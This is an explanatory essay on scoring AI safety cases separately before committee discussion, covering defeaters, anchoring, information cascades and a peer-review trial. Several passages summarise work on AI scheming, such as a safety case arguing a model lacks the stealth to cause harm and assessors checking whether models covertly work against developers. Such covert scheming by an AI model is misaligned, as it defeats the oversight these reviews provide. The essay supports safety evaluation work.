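# Structured independent assessment of AI safety cases before committee discussion

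## What is an AI safety case, and what does it mean to assess one independently?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers first wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, and AI companies have recently begun to adopt them for their most capable models. Someone has to judge whether a case is good enough to support a release decision, meaning a decision to deploy a model inside the company or to the public, with or without conditions. Structured independent assessment is one way to organise that judgement. Each reviewer scores the case alone, on dimensions fixed in advance, before the group discusses it. A dimension is a separately scored aspect of the case, such as how well a test represents real use.

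Suppose five people meet to decide whether a company may release a new model. All five have read the safety case. The head of research, whose team ran the tests, speaks first. She calls the case the strongest the company has produced and puts the chance of serious misuse at one in a thousand. A security engineer arrived with a doubt about one of the tests, but she knows the tests better than he does, and he describes his doubt as minor. Two members who had no firm view repeat her number. The committee approves the release unanimously. Nobody has lied, and the model may well be safe, but someone reading the minutes can't tell whether all five people judged the case to be good or only one did.

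According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before people outside the company can use it.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case. The objectives state what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The paper's illustrative objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Test results alone are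 therefore not a safety case, because the developer still has to explain why they are enough.

A very small safety case might read, "This model cannot help a novice break into a company's network, because it fails tests A and B." Test A asks the model to find a flaw in a piece of software, and test B asks it to combine several flaws into a working attack. The claim is what the model cannot do, and the evidence is the record of failed tests. The argument is the step that joins them, which this example leaves mostly implicit in the word "because". In full, the argument is that the model would pass A or B if it could give such help, and it passes neither, so it cannot give such help. The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether the first premise is true, and on whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

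Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. They expected early AI safety cases to rely on it because tests of dangerous capabilities already existed. They also expected it to stop working once a model shows those capabilities in tests. The developer then has to make a harder argument, such as that safeguards will contain the model or that the model reliably behaves well.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a claim in a safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that it may meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack, and the network example can illustrate each kind:

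- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim false. An outside tester has already used the model to break into a network.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. Half the runs of test B crashed because of a software fault, so the failures say little about the model.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The model really does fail both tests, but a novice with a stolen password needs neither skill.

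One reason to have several reviewers is that the person best placed to spot the crashed runs is probably not the person who knows how network intruders work. Under the method described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. By that standard, the committee in the scene above approved an incomplete case, because the team had neither dismissed the engineer's doubt nor accepted it as residual.

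Real cases have the same structure. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer does not want. The company argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model fell short. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, questioned whether a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. This required no stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a lapse in ordinary controls.

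### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before safety cases spread, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that their systems were safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking comprehensively about how its own system might fail. The aerospace, defence and self-driving car industries adopted safety cases later.

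Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer produces the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and then it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board or regulator. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides, as the committee in the scene does.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance, and Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for those that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also object that AI developers tend to write the argument after the model exists, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the start of design. Someone arguing that a finished product is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that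 a capable review body is essential, because errors and this kind of confirmation bias may otherwise badly distort the case.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People who call for independent review usually mean *external* review, which is done by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "independent" in this sense when it recommends third-party audits, and it notes the difficulty that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies. Statisticians and psychologists also call judgements independent when they are *separate*, meaning that each person makes theirs without seeing anyone else's. A review can be either external or separate without being both.

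The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are an example of the first possibility. Their members are outside experts, and the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) describes their advice as independent. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn, so the last to vote had heard all the other votes. The FDA worried about "momentum" and recommended that members vote simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that unanimous votes then fell from around 45% of questions to 26%, and attributes most of the fall to broader discussion before the vote. Simultaneous votes are still only partly separate, because members cast them after talking to each other.

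The argument over OpenAI's outside assessors in November 2026 was entirely about the external kind. The company announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from within. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo could speak to and could withhold information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Even if OpenAI met all of these serious objections, the programme would still not supply separate judgements of one case that could be compared, because the four organisations have different jobs,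 as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out. For example, Apollo asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Five employees who each write down a score before a meeting are separate but not external assessors. They share an employer and probably the same hopes for the product, but none of them has heard the head of research's opinion before scoring. Using employees can also be practical because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, an internal safety team may have more time and more hands-on knowledge of the models than a more detached reviewer, such as an ethics board.

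Barrett and colleagues' assessment was independent in two ways. The six reviewers came from outside Google DeepMind and had little contact with it, and each read the safety case and noted doubts alone before the group began its joint analysis. Barrett and colleagues recommend "individual assessment followed by group discussion" to guard against group-think. However, the reviewers' first reading was unstructured and did not produce scores on fixed dimensions.

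### Bias and noise

The two kinds of independence deal with different kinds of error. Bias is a shared error in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. Suppose that five reviewers score, from 0 to 10, how well test A represents real use, and that later experience shows the right score to have been 4. Here are two panels that might have done the scoring:

| | Scores | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
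|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | +3 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Panel 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The last column follows from the two before it, because mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Panel 1 is the worse panel, even though most people in the room would trust it more because its members agree.

Averaging reviewers' scores removes much of the noise but none of the bias. If each score has a standard deviation of σ and the reviewers' errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With five reviewers and σ = 2, that is about 0.9. If the reviewers influence one another and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the average is σ√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*). At *r* = 0.5 it is about 1.5, and at *r* = 1 it is 2, the same as for a single reviewer. This is the statistical reason for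 having reviewers score separately. When the head of research opens with a 7 and the others move their scores towards hers, the scores vary less and the panel looks more reliable, but any error in her score now affects theirs too.

Noise, the scatter in a set of judgements, can be measured without knowing the right answer. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates this with teams of five shooters. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is not visible, an observer can see how widely the shots scattered but not whether the whole team was aiming too far left. Reviewers of a safety case are nearly always in the same position, since nobody knows the true risk on the day of the decision. They can measure their noise by comparing separate scores, but they cannot infer from agreement that they are right, because they may share a bias. A shared bias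 towards release is the main reason for bringing in outsiders, though outsiders may have biases of their own.

Judgments can vary widely even among professionals who use the same methods. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical data on one company. Two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, and the firm's leaders were unaware of this. How much AI reviewers differ is a separate empirical question.

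### Three parts, three faults

**Fixed dimensions** help keep reviewers from reaching an overall verdict too early. In the same interview, Daniel Kahneman says that people jump to a conclusion on very little information and then look for confirmation. He expects that breaking a problem into parts and judging each on the facts will interrupt this habit. Fixed dimensions also ensure that reviewers answer the same question. When Barrett and colleagues weighed DeepMind's evidence, they asked whether the tests captured the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether that result would carry over to real use. A reviewer who says only that the evidence is "adequate" might mean any of these. The dimensions may miss the most important defeater because nobody had thought of it when they were chosen, so reviewers also need room to record doubts that fit nowhere else.

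Separate scores counter the pull of early opinions. Sibony gives the example of forecasting next year's inflation. Three colleagues who each write down a forecast will differ widely, but if one of them is the boss and gives hers first, with reasons, the other two will gradually move toward it and hesitate to say how far they disagree.

**Discussion afterwards** lets reviewers share what only some of them noticed. Suppose four reviewers give test B an 8, and the fifth, the only one to notice the crashed runs, gives it a 2. The average is 6.8 and the median is 8, but neither is useful if she is right. She has to tell the others what she saw so they can change their scores. The group still needs an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one result. The choice of rule matters here because one that let any reviewer veto the case would have stopped it immediately.

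A committee member who speaks up may still not be heard. The British Psychological Society reported an experiment in which 180 students, in groups of three, chose among job candidates. Each student had information the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that began by announcing their preferences shared less of this information and made worse choices. Students choosing a job candidate differ from engineers judging a model, but the result suggests that a chair who collects scores privately and then reads them out at the start of the meeting could lose part of the benefit of collecting them privately.

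### Three questions to keep apart

The argument that AI companies should have committee members score safety cases separately, and would then release fewer dangerous models, depends on three separate questions: how much, if at all, early speakers influence groups like these; whether structured independent assessment reduces that influence; and whether reducing it changes what gets released.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The head of research may sway everyone in the room towards a verdict that they would have reached anyway. Separate scoring may preserve five honest opinions that all contain the same mistake. A committee that only advises can uncover a sharp disagreement and still be overruled. The FDA, for example, takes its advisers' votes seriously but makes the final decision itself. An experiment on anchoring, the influence of an early number on later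 judgements, helps answer only the first question. Answering the last requires comparing actual release decisions made with and without the procedure.

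## How far does a number seen first pull later judgements?

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). It stopped at 10 for one group and at 65 for another. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had no reason to take the number as a hint. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

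The usual measure of this pull is the anchoring index, which comes from a method that Jacowitz and Kahneman published in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, puts the typical range in human studies at 0.3 to 0.6. Jacowitz and Kahneman first questioned a group that saw no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers as their anchors, so the anchors were low or high but not absurd.

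The index measures how far estimates move, not how wrong they become. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a mistake. But a developer's risk rating comes from people who know the model well, so a reviewer who moves towards it may become more accurate.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 but only 512 for 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. The correct answer to both is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then not adjusted upwards far enough. If this explanation is right, people should adjust in one direction, away from the anchor, and they should adjust further when they try harder.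 Payment did not help, which counts against the explanation, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers a related idea, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

A second explanation is selective recall. Someone who asks herself whether the answer could be 65 looks for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still in her mind when she makes her own estimate. If this is right, an anchor changes what people believe, and prompting them for contrary evidence should weaken its effect. This explanation would be the most worrying for a safety case, because a reviewer who had read "low risk" would remember the reassuring evidence more easily than the crashed test runs, and would probably write down fewer defeaters.

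The third explanation is that the anchor shifts people's sense of the scale without changing their beliefs. After 65, an answer of 40 feels low. A reviewer might have the same opinion of a test as she would have had without the anchor, but express it as a 6 instead of a 4. Her written comments should then be unaffected. Some evidence from mock trials fits this explanation. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), cite a study in which a larger claim for damages raised the award without changing how badly people thought the plaintiff had suffered.

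Researchers have not settled on either of these last two explanations. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes a finding that "7,300 m" produces higher estimates than "7.3 km". Selective recall has trouble explaining this, because the same distance should bring the same evidence to mind. But the psychologist Štěpán Bahník published two papers in 2021 whose titles challenge both accounts: *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* and *Anchoring without scale distortion*. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest that each theory may explain only some cases.

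### Experts

Expertise slightly weakened the pull of a first number in a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. Estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspected a house and valued it, using information booklets that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The index, calculated from averages, is 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students who did the same exercise. An asking price resembles a developer's risk rating more than a number from a wheel does, because it comes from an interested party who may have relevant knowledge.

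In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether even a number that legal professionals believed to be random would affect their sentencing. Participants read about a shoplifting case and rolled two dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.42.

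This experiment had only 52 participants, though people often cite it as proof that dice sway judges. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate its effect size, Cohen's *d*, as 0.80, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart. Their 95% confidence interval corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 1.4, so the dice may have had a very large effect or only a small one.

The wider legal evidence is stronger. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The average effect was *d* = 0.58 when studies compared an anchor with no anchor, and *d* = 0.91 when they compared a high anchor with a low one. They found some signs of publication bias, so the true averages may be lower. Results also varied widely. In experiments with experienced international arbitrators, the difference between high and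 low anchors ranged from *d* = 0.03 to *d* = 1.75. An average from studies of sentencing and damages is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a particular committee.

Choosing reviewers who resist anchors is not practical either, because psychologists cannot yet reliably measure how prone a given person is to anchoring, according to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. First-hand knowledge may not protect people, since *What have I just done?* reports that anchors shifted even their judgements of their own recent behaviour.

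### Does the effect replicate?

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated tests of 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Four questions tested anchoring, including one about the population of Chicago, and all four produced a significant effect in every sample. Two other effects, in which pictures of flags or money supposedly changed people's political attitudes, failed to replicate.

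The replication's effects were also larger than the original's, with a *d* between 1.17 and 2.42 against 0.93. This probably doesn't mean that people had become easier to anchor, because the original figure was an average over 15 questions in a different design. The replication also dropped the "higher or lower" question and instead told people a true limit, either that Chicago has more than 200,000 residents or that it has fewer than 5 million. A true limit is useful information, so some of the shift in people's guesses was sensible. The average guesses in the project's public data were 1.03 million and 3.00 million, which gives an index of 0.41, similar to the other studies.

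Anchoring looks weaker when people state what they would pay or accept for something. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of such prices. Effects were strong and consistent in the early studies but weaker and less consistent in later ones. A safety score is a judgement about evidence rather than a statement of taste, so the estimation and legal studies are probably the better guide. Still, the decline is a reason not to treat 0.4 as fixed.

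### Discussion, counter-arguments and counter-anchors

Glen Whyte and James Sebenius found in 1997 that groups relied on irrelevant anchors about as much as individuals did. This would be expected if all the members had seen the same number, because their opinions would already have moved in the same direction before the discussion started. Discussion is more likely to expose the error if at least one committee member formed a view without seeing the anchor.

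The best-known remedy for individuals is to "consider the opposite", which means listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested it in 2000 by asking 60 German car experts to value a used car. The researcher suggested a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts' valuations averaged 2,520 marks after the lower suggestion and 3,563 after the higher one, an index of 0.47. When the researcher also asked for arguments against the suggested value, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, and the index fell to 0.16.

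That is a large improvement from one question, and selective recall predicts it. But this was one small study, and a third of the effect remained. The experts were also told which number to argue against, which a reviewer may not be.

Giving reviewers a rival number is a less promising remedy. *Combined anchoring* (2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students. The prosecution's and the defence's recommended sentences both influenced the students, whichever came first. The data best fitted the explanation that each recommendation influenced different students. If reviewers behave the same way, adding an outside assessor's rating to the developer's could split the panel between the two ratings without helping anyone judge independently.

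### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers can ask a language model to read a safety case with them, but an earlier score can pull the model's judgement too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. Seven models gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. The effect was much weaker for code review than for summaries, factual answers or creative writing. The prompts with a previous score also included an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole drop.

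In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 on one summarising task, neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the drop. The warning helped in a separate classification task. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant scores out of the prompt.

Vaccaro's results are a reason for caution about any single experiment of this kind. She ran one simple anchoring test on nine models in 2,430 versions, varying details such as the wording, the question and the distance of the anchor. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, or none, and defended either choice.

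The order in which newer models see evidence can also affect their answers. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, questions to answer by searching a small set of documents. Nine of the models gave detectably more wrong answers when the document supporting the wrong answer came first in the search results. For GPT-5.6 Sol the rise was 45.5 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. The two tasks differed in other ways, but a reviewer would probably do better to give the model the whole safety case than to let it search for the relevant parts. Xiao and Yu also found that instructions that made models open more counter-evidence sometimes coincided with lower accuracy, so telling a model to "consider the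 opposite" needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### The developer's own rating

In the committee described earlier, separate scoring would have kept the head of research's opening remark from influencing the security engineer. But the safety case also contained the same number, one in a thousand, and every reviewer reads the case. They would all still have started with the same anchor before anyone spoke or voted.

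In the second panel in the table on bias and noise, five reviewers gave a test scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the right score was 4. If the developer rated its own test at 8 and each reviewer moved 40% of the way towards that rating, in line with the human studies, the scores would become 3.8, 5.0, 5.6, 6.2 and 7.4. The average would rise from 4 to 5.6, while the standard deviation would fall from 2.0 to 1.2. Adding reviewers would not remove this bias, because they would also see the developer's rating.

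The simplest remedy is to withhold the developer's ratings until the reviewers have given their own. Someone outside the panel, such as the committee's secretary, prepares a copy of the safety case without the developer's overall risk rating, test scores or phrases such as "very low risk". The reviewers score this copy before they receive the full version. They may then change their scores if they write down why, and the committee keeps both sets.

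Showing the rating at the second stage matters because the developer may be right. A reviewer who moves from 4 to 6 after learning of a test she had overlooked has a reason that the others can check. If she cannot give a reason, the rating itself may have pulled her. The committee can also divide each move by the distance between the reviewer's first rating and the developer's. If the developer's rating is 8, a move from 4 to 6 gives 0.5. This probably understates how far the rating would have pulled someone who read it first, because the reviewer has already committed to a view.

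Withholding a number is safer than asking people to ignore it. Judges are supposed to disregard inadmissible evidence, yet Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which a figure from such evidence still acted as an anchor. Withholding also works whichever explanation of anchoring is correct, since a number the reviewer has not seen cannot affect her starting point, her memory or her sense of the scale. At least one group of outside reviewers of a real AI safety case has advised judging the risk before reading the developer's view.

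The secretary can't remove every possible anchor. Reviewers will know that the developer considers the system safe enough, even if they don't know how confident the developer is. They also need the test results and the risk threshold, and a threshold such as one in ten million per year may act as an anchor. Employees on the panel may have heard the risk rating weeks before. The evidence for the remedy comes mostly from studies of house prices, prison sentences and general knowledge questions, so it is unclear how strongly a risk rating would influence a specialist who had spent days examining the tests behind it.

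## Does the first person to speak sway a committee?

Someone has to speak first, even in a committee that withholds the developer's risk rating. A first-speaker effect occurs when the group's outcome depends on who speaks or votes first. The largest randomised trial found no such effect, but its reviewers had all written down a score before the discussion began. Studies of committees whose members voted aloud in turn found signs of the effect, but differ on how much the early votes mattered.

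### Four advantages of the head of research

In the committee described earlier, the head of research spoke first. She also gave her verdict first, held a senior post and was known as the expert on the tests, because her team had run them. Any one of these could have swayed the other members, and each calls for a different remedy.

The first person to speak need not be the first to vote. According to a reference work quoted in *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001), US Supreme Court justices used to discuss a case in descending order of seniority but vote in ascending order, reportedly to spare the junior justices pressure from their elders. In more recent practice, each justice's opening comments usually reveal how he or she will vote, so the first to speak in effect votes first. The head of research likewise cast her vote, in effect, when she opened with a number.

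Seniority can influence a decision regardless of who speaks first. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at a 2022 artificial intelligence conference to typed discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. Each group had 242 papers with both senior and junior reviewers. The final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score for 50% of these papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden (p = 0.04). Senior reviewers posted fewer messages per paper when names were visible, so the difference didn't come from their talking more. The group with visible names had slightly more senior reviewers, which may explain a little of the gap.

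Expertise, unlike seniority, gives other people a good reason to defer. The security engineer was probably right to trust the head of research on how her team ran the tests, but he had less reason to trust her on how network intruders work.

### Following for information and following for approval

People also follow others for different reasons. The engineer may have followed her for information, concluding that his doubt was probably mistaken because someone better informed did not share it. Or he may have followed her for approval, still believing his doubt was justified but playing it down to avoid annoying her.

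It is often sensible to follow others because they may know something you don't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that humans and other animals evolved to learn from others because others often know something useful. But people also follow others to win their approval, and may do so even when they know the group is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the early 1950s, some people gave a plainly incorrect answer after several others had given it.

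Hiding names reduces the pressure to please others, but members can still treat early votes as evidence of the right answer. If the first two members are wrong, the rest can therefore make the same mistake, even if they are all strangers who only want to be right.

### How an information cascade works

In an information cascade, one person after another follows earlier choices instead of acting on their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when nobody is timid or wants to conform. Their example is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Since no referee judges perfectly, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting it too.

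Suppose a committee has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and yes and no are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each member studies the safety case alone and reaches the right view 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent. They then vote aloud in turn, saying only yes or no. If the earlier votes and a member's own view are equally strong evidence for opposite answers, she follows her own view.

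The first member votes as she sees it. If the second member disagrees with her, their views cancel out, so he also votes as he sees it. The first two votes therefore reflect what each member privately thinks. If both are yes, a third member who privately thinks no is outnumbered two to one and votes yes. She would have voted yes whatever she thought, so the fourth member learns nothing from her vote. He has the same two informative votes to go on, so he also votes yes whatever he thinks, as does everyone after him. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third member is in the same position as the first.

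The first two members are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. For a committee of five, the chance of a correct majority is

0.49 + 0.42 × (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7) ≈ 0.82.

If the five vote by secret ballot instead, the probability that at least three of them, and therefore the majority, are right is about 0.84. The table also gives the figures for fifteen members and for unanimous votes.

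| | Five, secret | Five, in turn | Fifteen, secret | Fifteen, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 82% | 95% | 84% |
| Vote is unanimous | 17% | 58% | 0.5% | 58% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 99% | 84% | over 99.9% | 84% |

Voting in turn lowers the accuracy of a committee of fifteen by 11 percentage points, but that of a committee of five by only two. In a small panel, the larger harm may be that a unanimous vote looks like stronger evidence than it is. Five secret votes for release would be wrong about one time in 70, while five votes in turn would be wrong about one time in six, because only the first two contain any evidence. The minutes would record the same result in both cases, so a board that read them could easily mistake the weaker evidence for the stronger.

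The result depends on how members break ties. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a member with balanced evidence tosses a coin instead of following her own view. This makes the second vote weaker evidence, since it may reflect only the coin toss, yet two matching votes are still enough to sway the third member. Under this rule, five members voting in turn are right only about 75% of the time, hardly better than one person deciding alone, and fifteen are no more accurate.

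Cascades are also fragile. Suppose fourteen members have voted yes and someone then shows the committee that half the runs of test B crashed. If this fact is as informative as one member's private view, it cancels one of the two votes that the cascade rests on. A fifteenth member with a doubt of her own is then back in a tie, and she votes no. The other twelve yes votes don't outweigh the new fact because they contained no information.

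A cascade depends on members announcing verdicts without sharing their evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare such a group with one whose members can see each other's evidence. The two groups behave identically until a cascade starts. After that, the group that sees all the evidence keeps learning, and a long enough run of contrary evidence changes its mind.

In a real committee, members who have read the same safety case will share some mistakes, so a secret ballot is less accurate than the table suggests. Members' confidence also varies, unlike in the example, and someone with strong evidence may hold out against two earlier votes.

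### Who should speak first?

One old practice is to have the most junior member speak first. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Jewish high court began with their junior members in capital cases. The idea is that junior members speak freely before they know what their seniors think.

Ottaviani and Sørensen tested this rule in a mathematical model of experts who care only about appearing well informed, where events later reveal who was right. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong prevailing view will conclude that the evidence is probably misleading and that reporting it would probably damage his reputation, so he agrees with the group. An expert who is right with probability *r* reports his evidence truthfully only while the group's estimated probability that the AI model is safe lies between 1 − *r* and *r*. If the head of research persuades the group that safety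 is 80% likely, a colleague who is right 70% of the time will agree with her whatever evidence he has seen.

A member who cared only about being right would behave the same way here, so an observer can't tell from the votes alone whether members followed for information or to protect their reputations.

Junior-first is not the best order for every committee. In one of the paper's examples, four members are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Favourable evidence from these members multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.67, 1.8, 2.78 and 5 respectively, and unfavourable evidence divides the odds by the same amounts. Suppose the first three have favourable evidence and the fourth, who is the best informed, has unfavourable evidence. Pooling their evidence gives odds of 1.67 × 1.8 × 2.78 ÷ 5, or about 1.67 to 1 in favour, so the committee should approve.

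If they speak from least to most expert, the first two bring the odds to 3 to 1. The third member's evidence can change the odds only by a factor of 2.78, which is too little to bring them below 1 to 1. She would therefore say yes whatever she had seen, and the others learn nothing from her answer. The fourth member's evidence then divides the odds by 5, to 0.6 to 1, and the committee wrongly rejects. If the third and fourth members swap places, the odds are already 0.6 to 1 when the less expert of the two speaks. Her answer now depends on her evidence, so the others can take it into account, and the committee approves.

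No simple rule replaces having junior members speak first. If the best-informed member speaks first, and her evidence would not outweigh everyone else's combined, nobody after her can speak credibly. With five members of nearly equal skill, no speaking order brings out all the relevant evidence. Making one member better informed can make the decision worse. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis that models two experts with career concerns, concludes that speaking in order of seniority generally works better than the reverse.

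The model leaves out much of what happens in a meeting. Each expert speaks once, can say only yes or no, and cannot prove anything, whereas a real engineer can show the crash log. But one of its results points to a possible weakness in structured independent assessment. Collecting everyone's view at the same time recovers all the evidence if the two answers start out equally likely, but if one starts out as the clear favourite, the less expert members still give the expected answer. A company that has just written a safety case usually expects it to pass, so a reviewer who thinks her manager will judge her by her score may write down the expected one, even when she is working alone and nobody has spoken yet.

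### A trial with 1,544 papers

The best direct test of whether the first speaker sways a discussion comes from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, selected 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. Three or four reviewers had already scored each paper from 1 to 6. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and then invited the most critical one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They invited both reviewers in each case so that the two halves would differ in who went first but not in who took part. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

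The requests worked reasonably well. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Openers had given their papers an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If openers pulled the others towards their own view, the first group's rate should have been higher. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). Reviewers' average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups. During the discussions, scores converged towards the reviewers' original average rather than towards the opener's score, and the openers moved towards that average too.

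The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +1 percentage points, so the results are hard to reconcile with a pull towards the opener of much more than one point. Many reviewers ignored the request to open, which dilutes any effect, but correcting for this by dividing by the 44-point difference in who opened raises the limit to only two or three points.

The 2020 preprint of the same title (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues) also analysed 937 papers whose reviewers' scores were at least two points apart. The acceptance rate was 21% when a favourable reviewer opened the discussion and 26% when a critical one did, again the opposite of what a first-speaker effect would predict (p = 0.079). Perhaps a critical opener who softens a little encourages others to be generous, but the trial provides no good evidence for this either.

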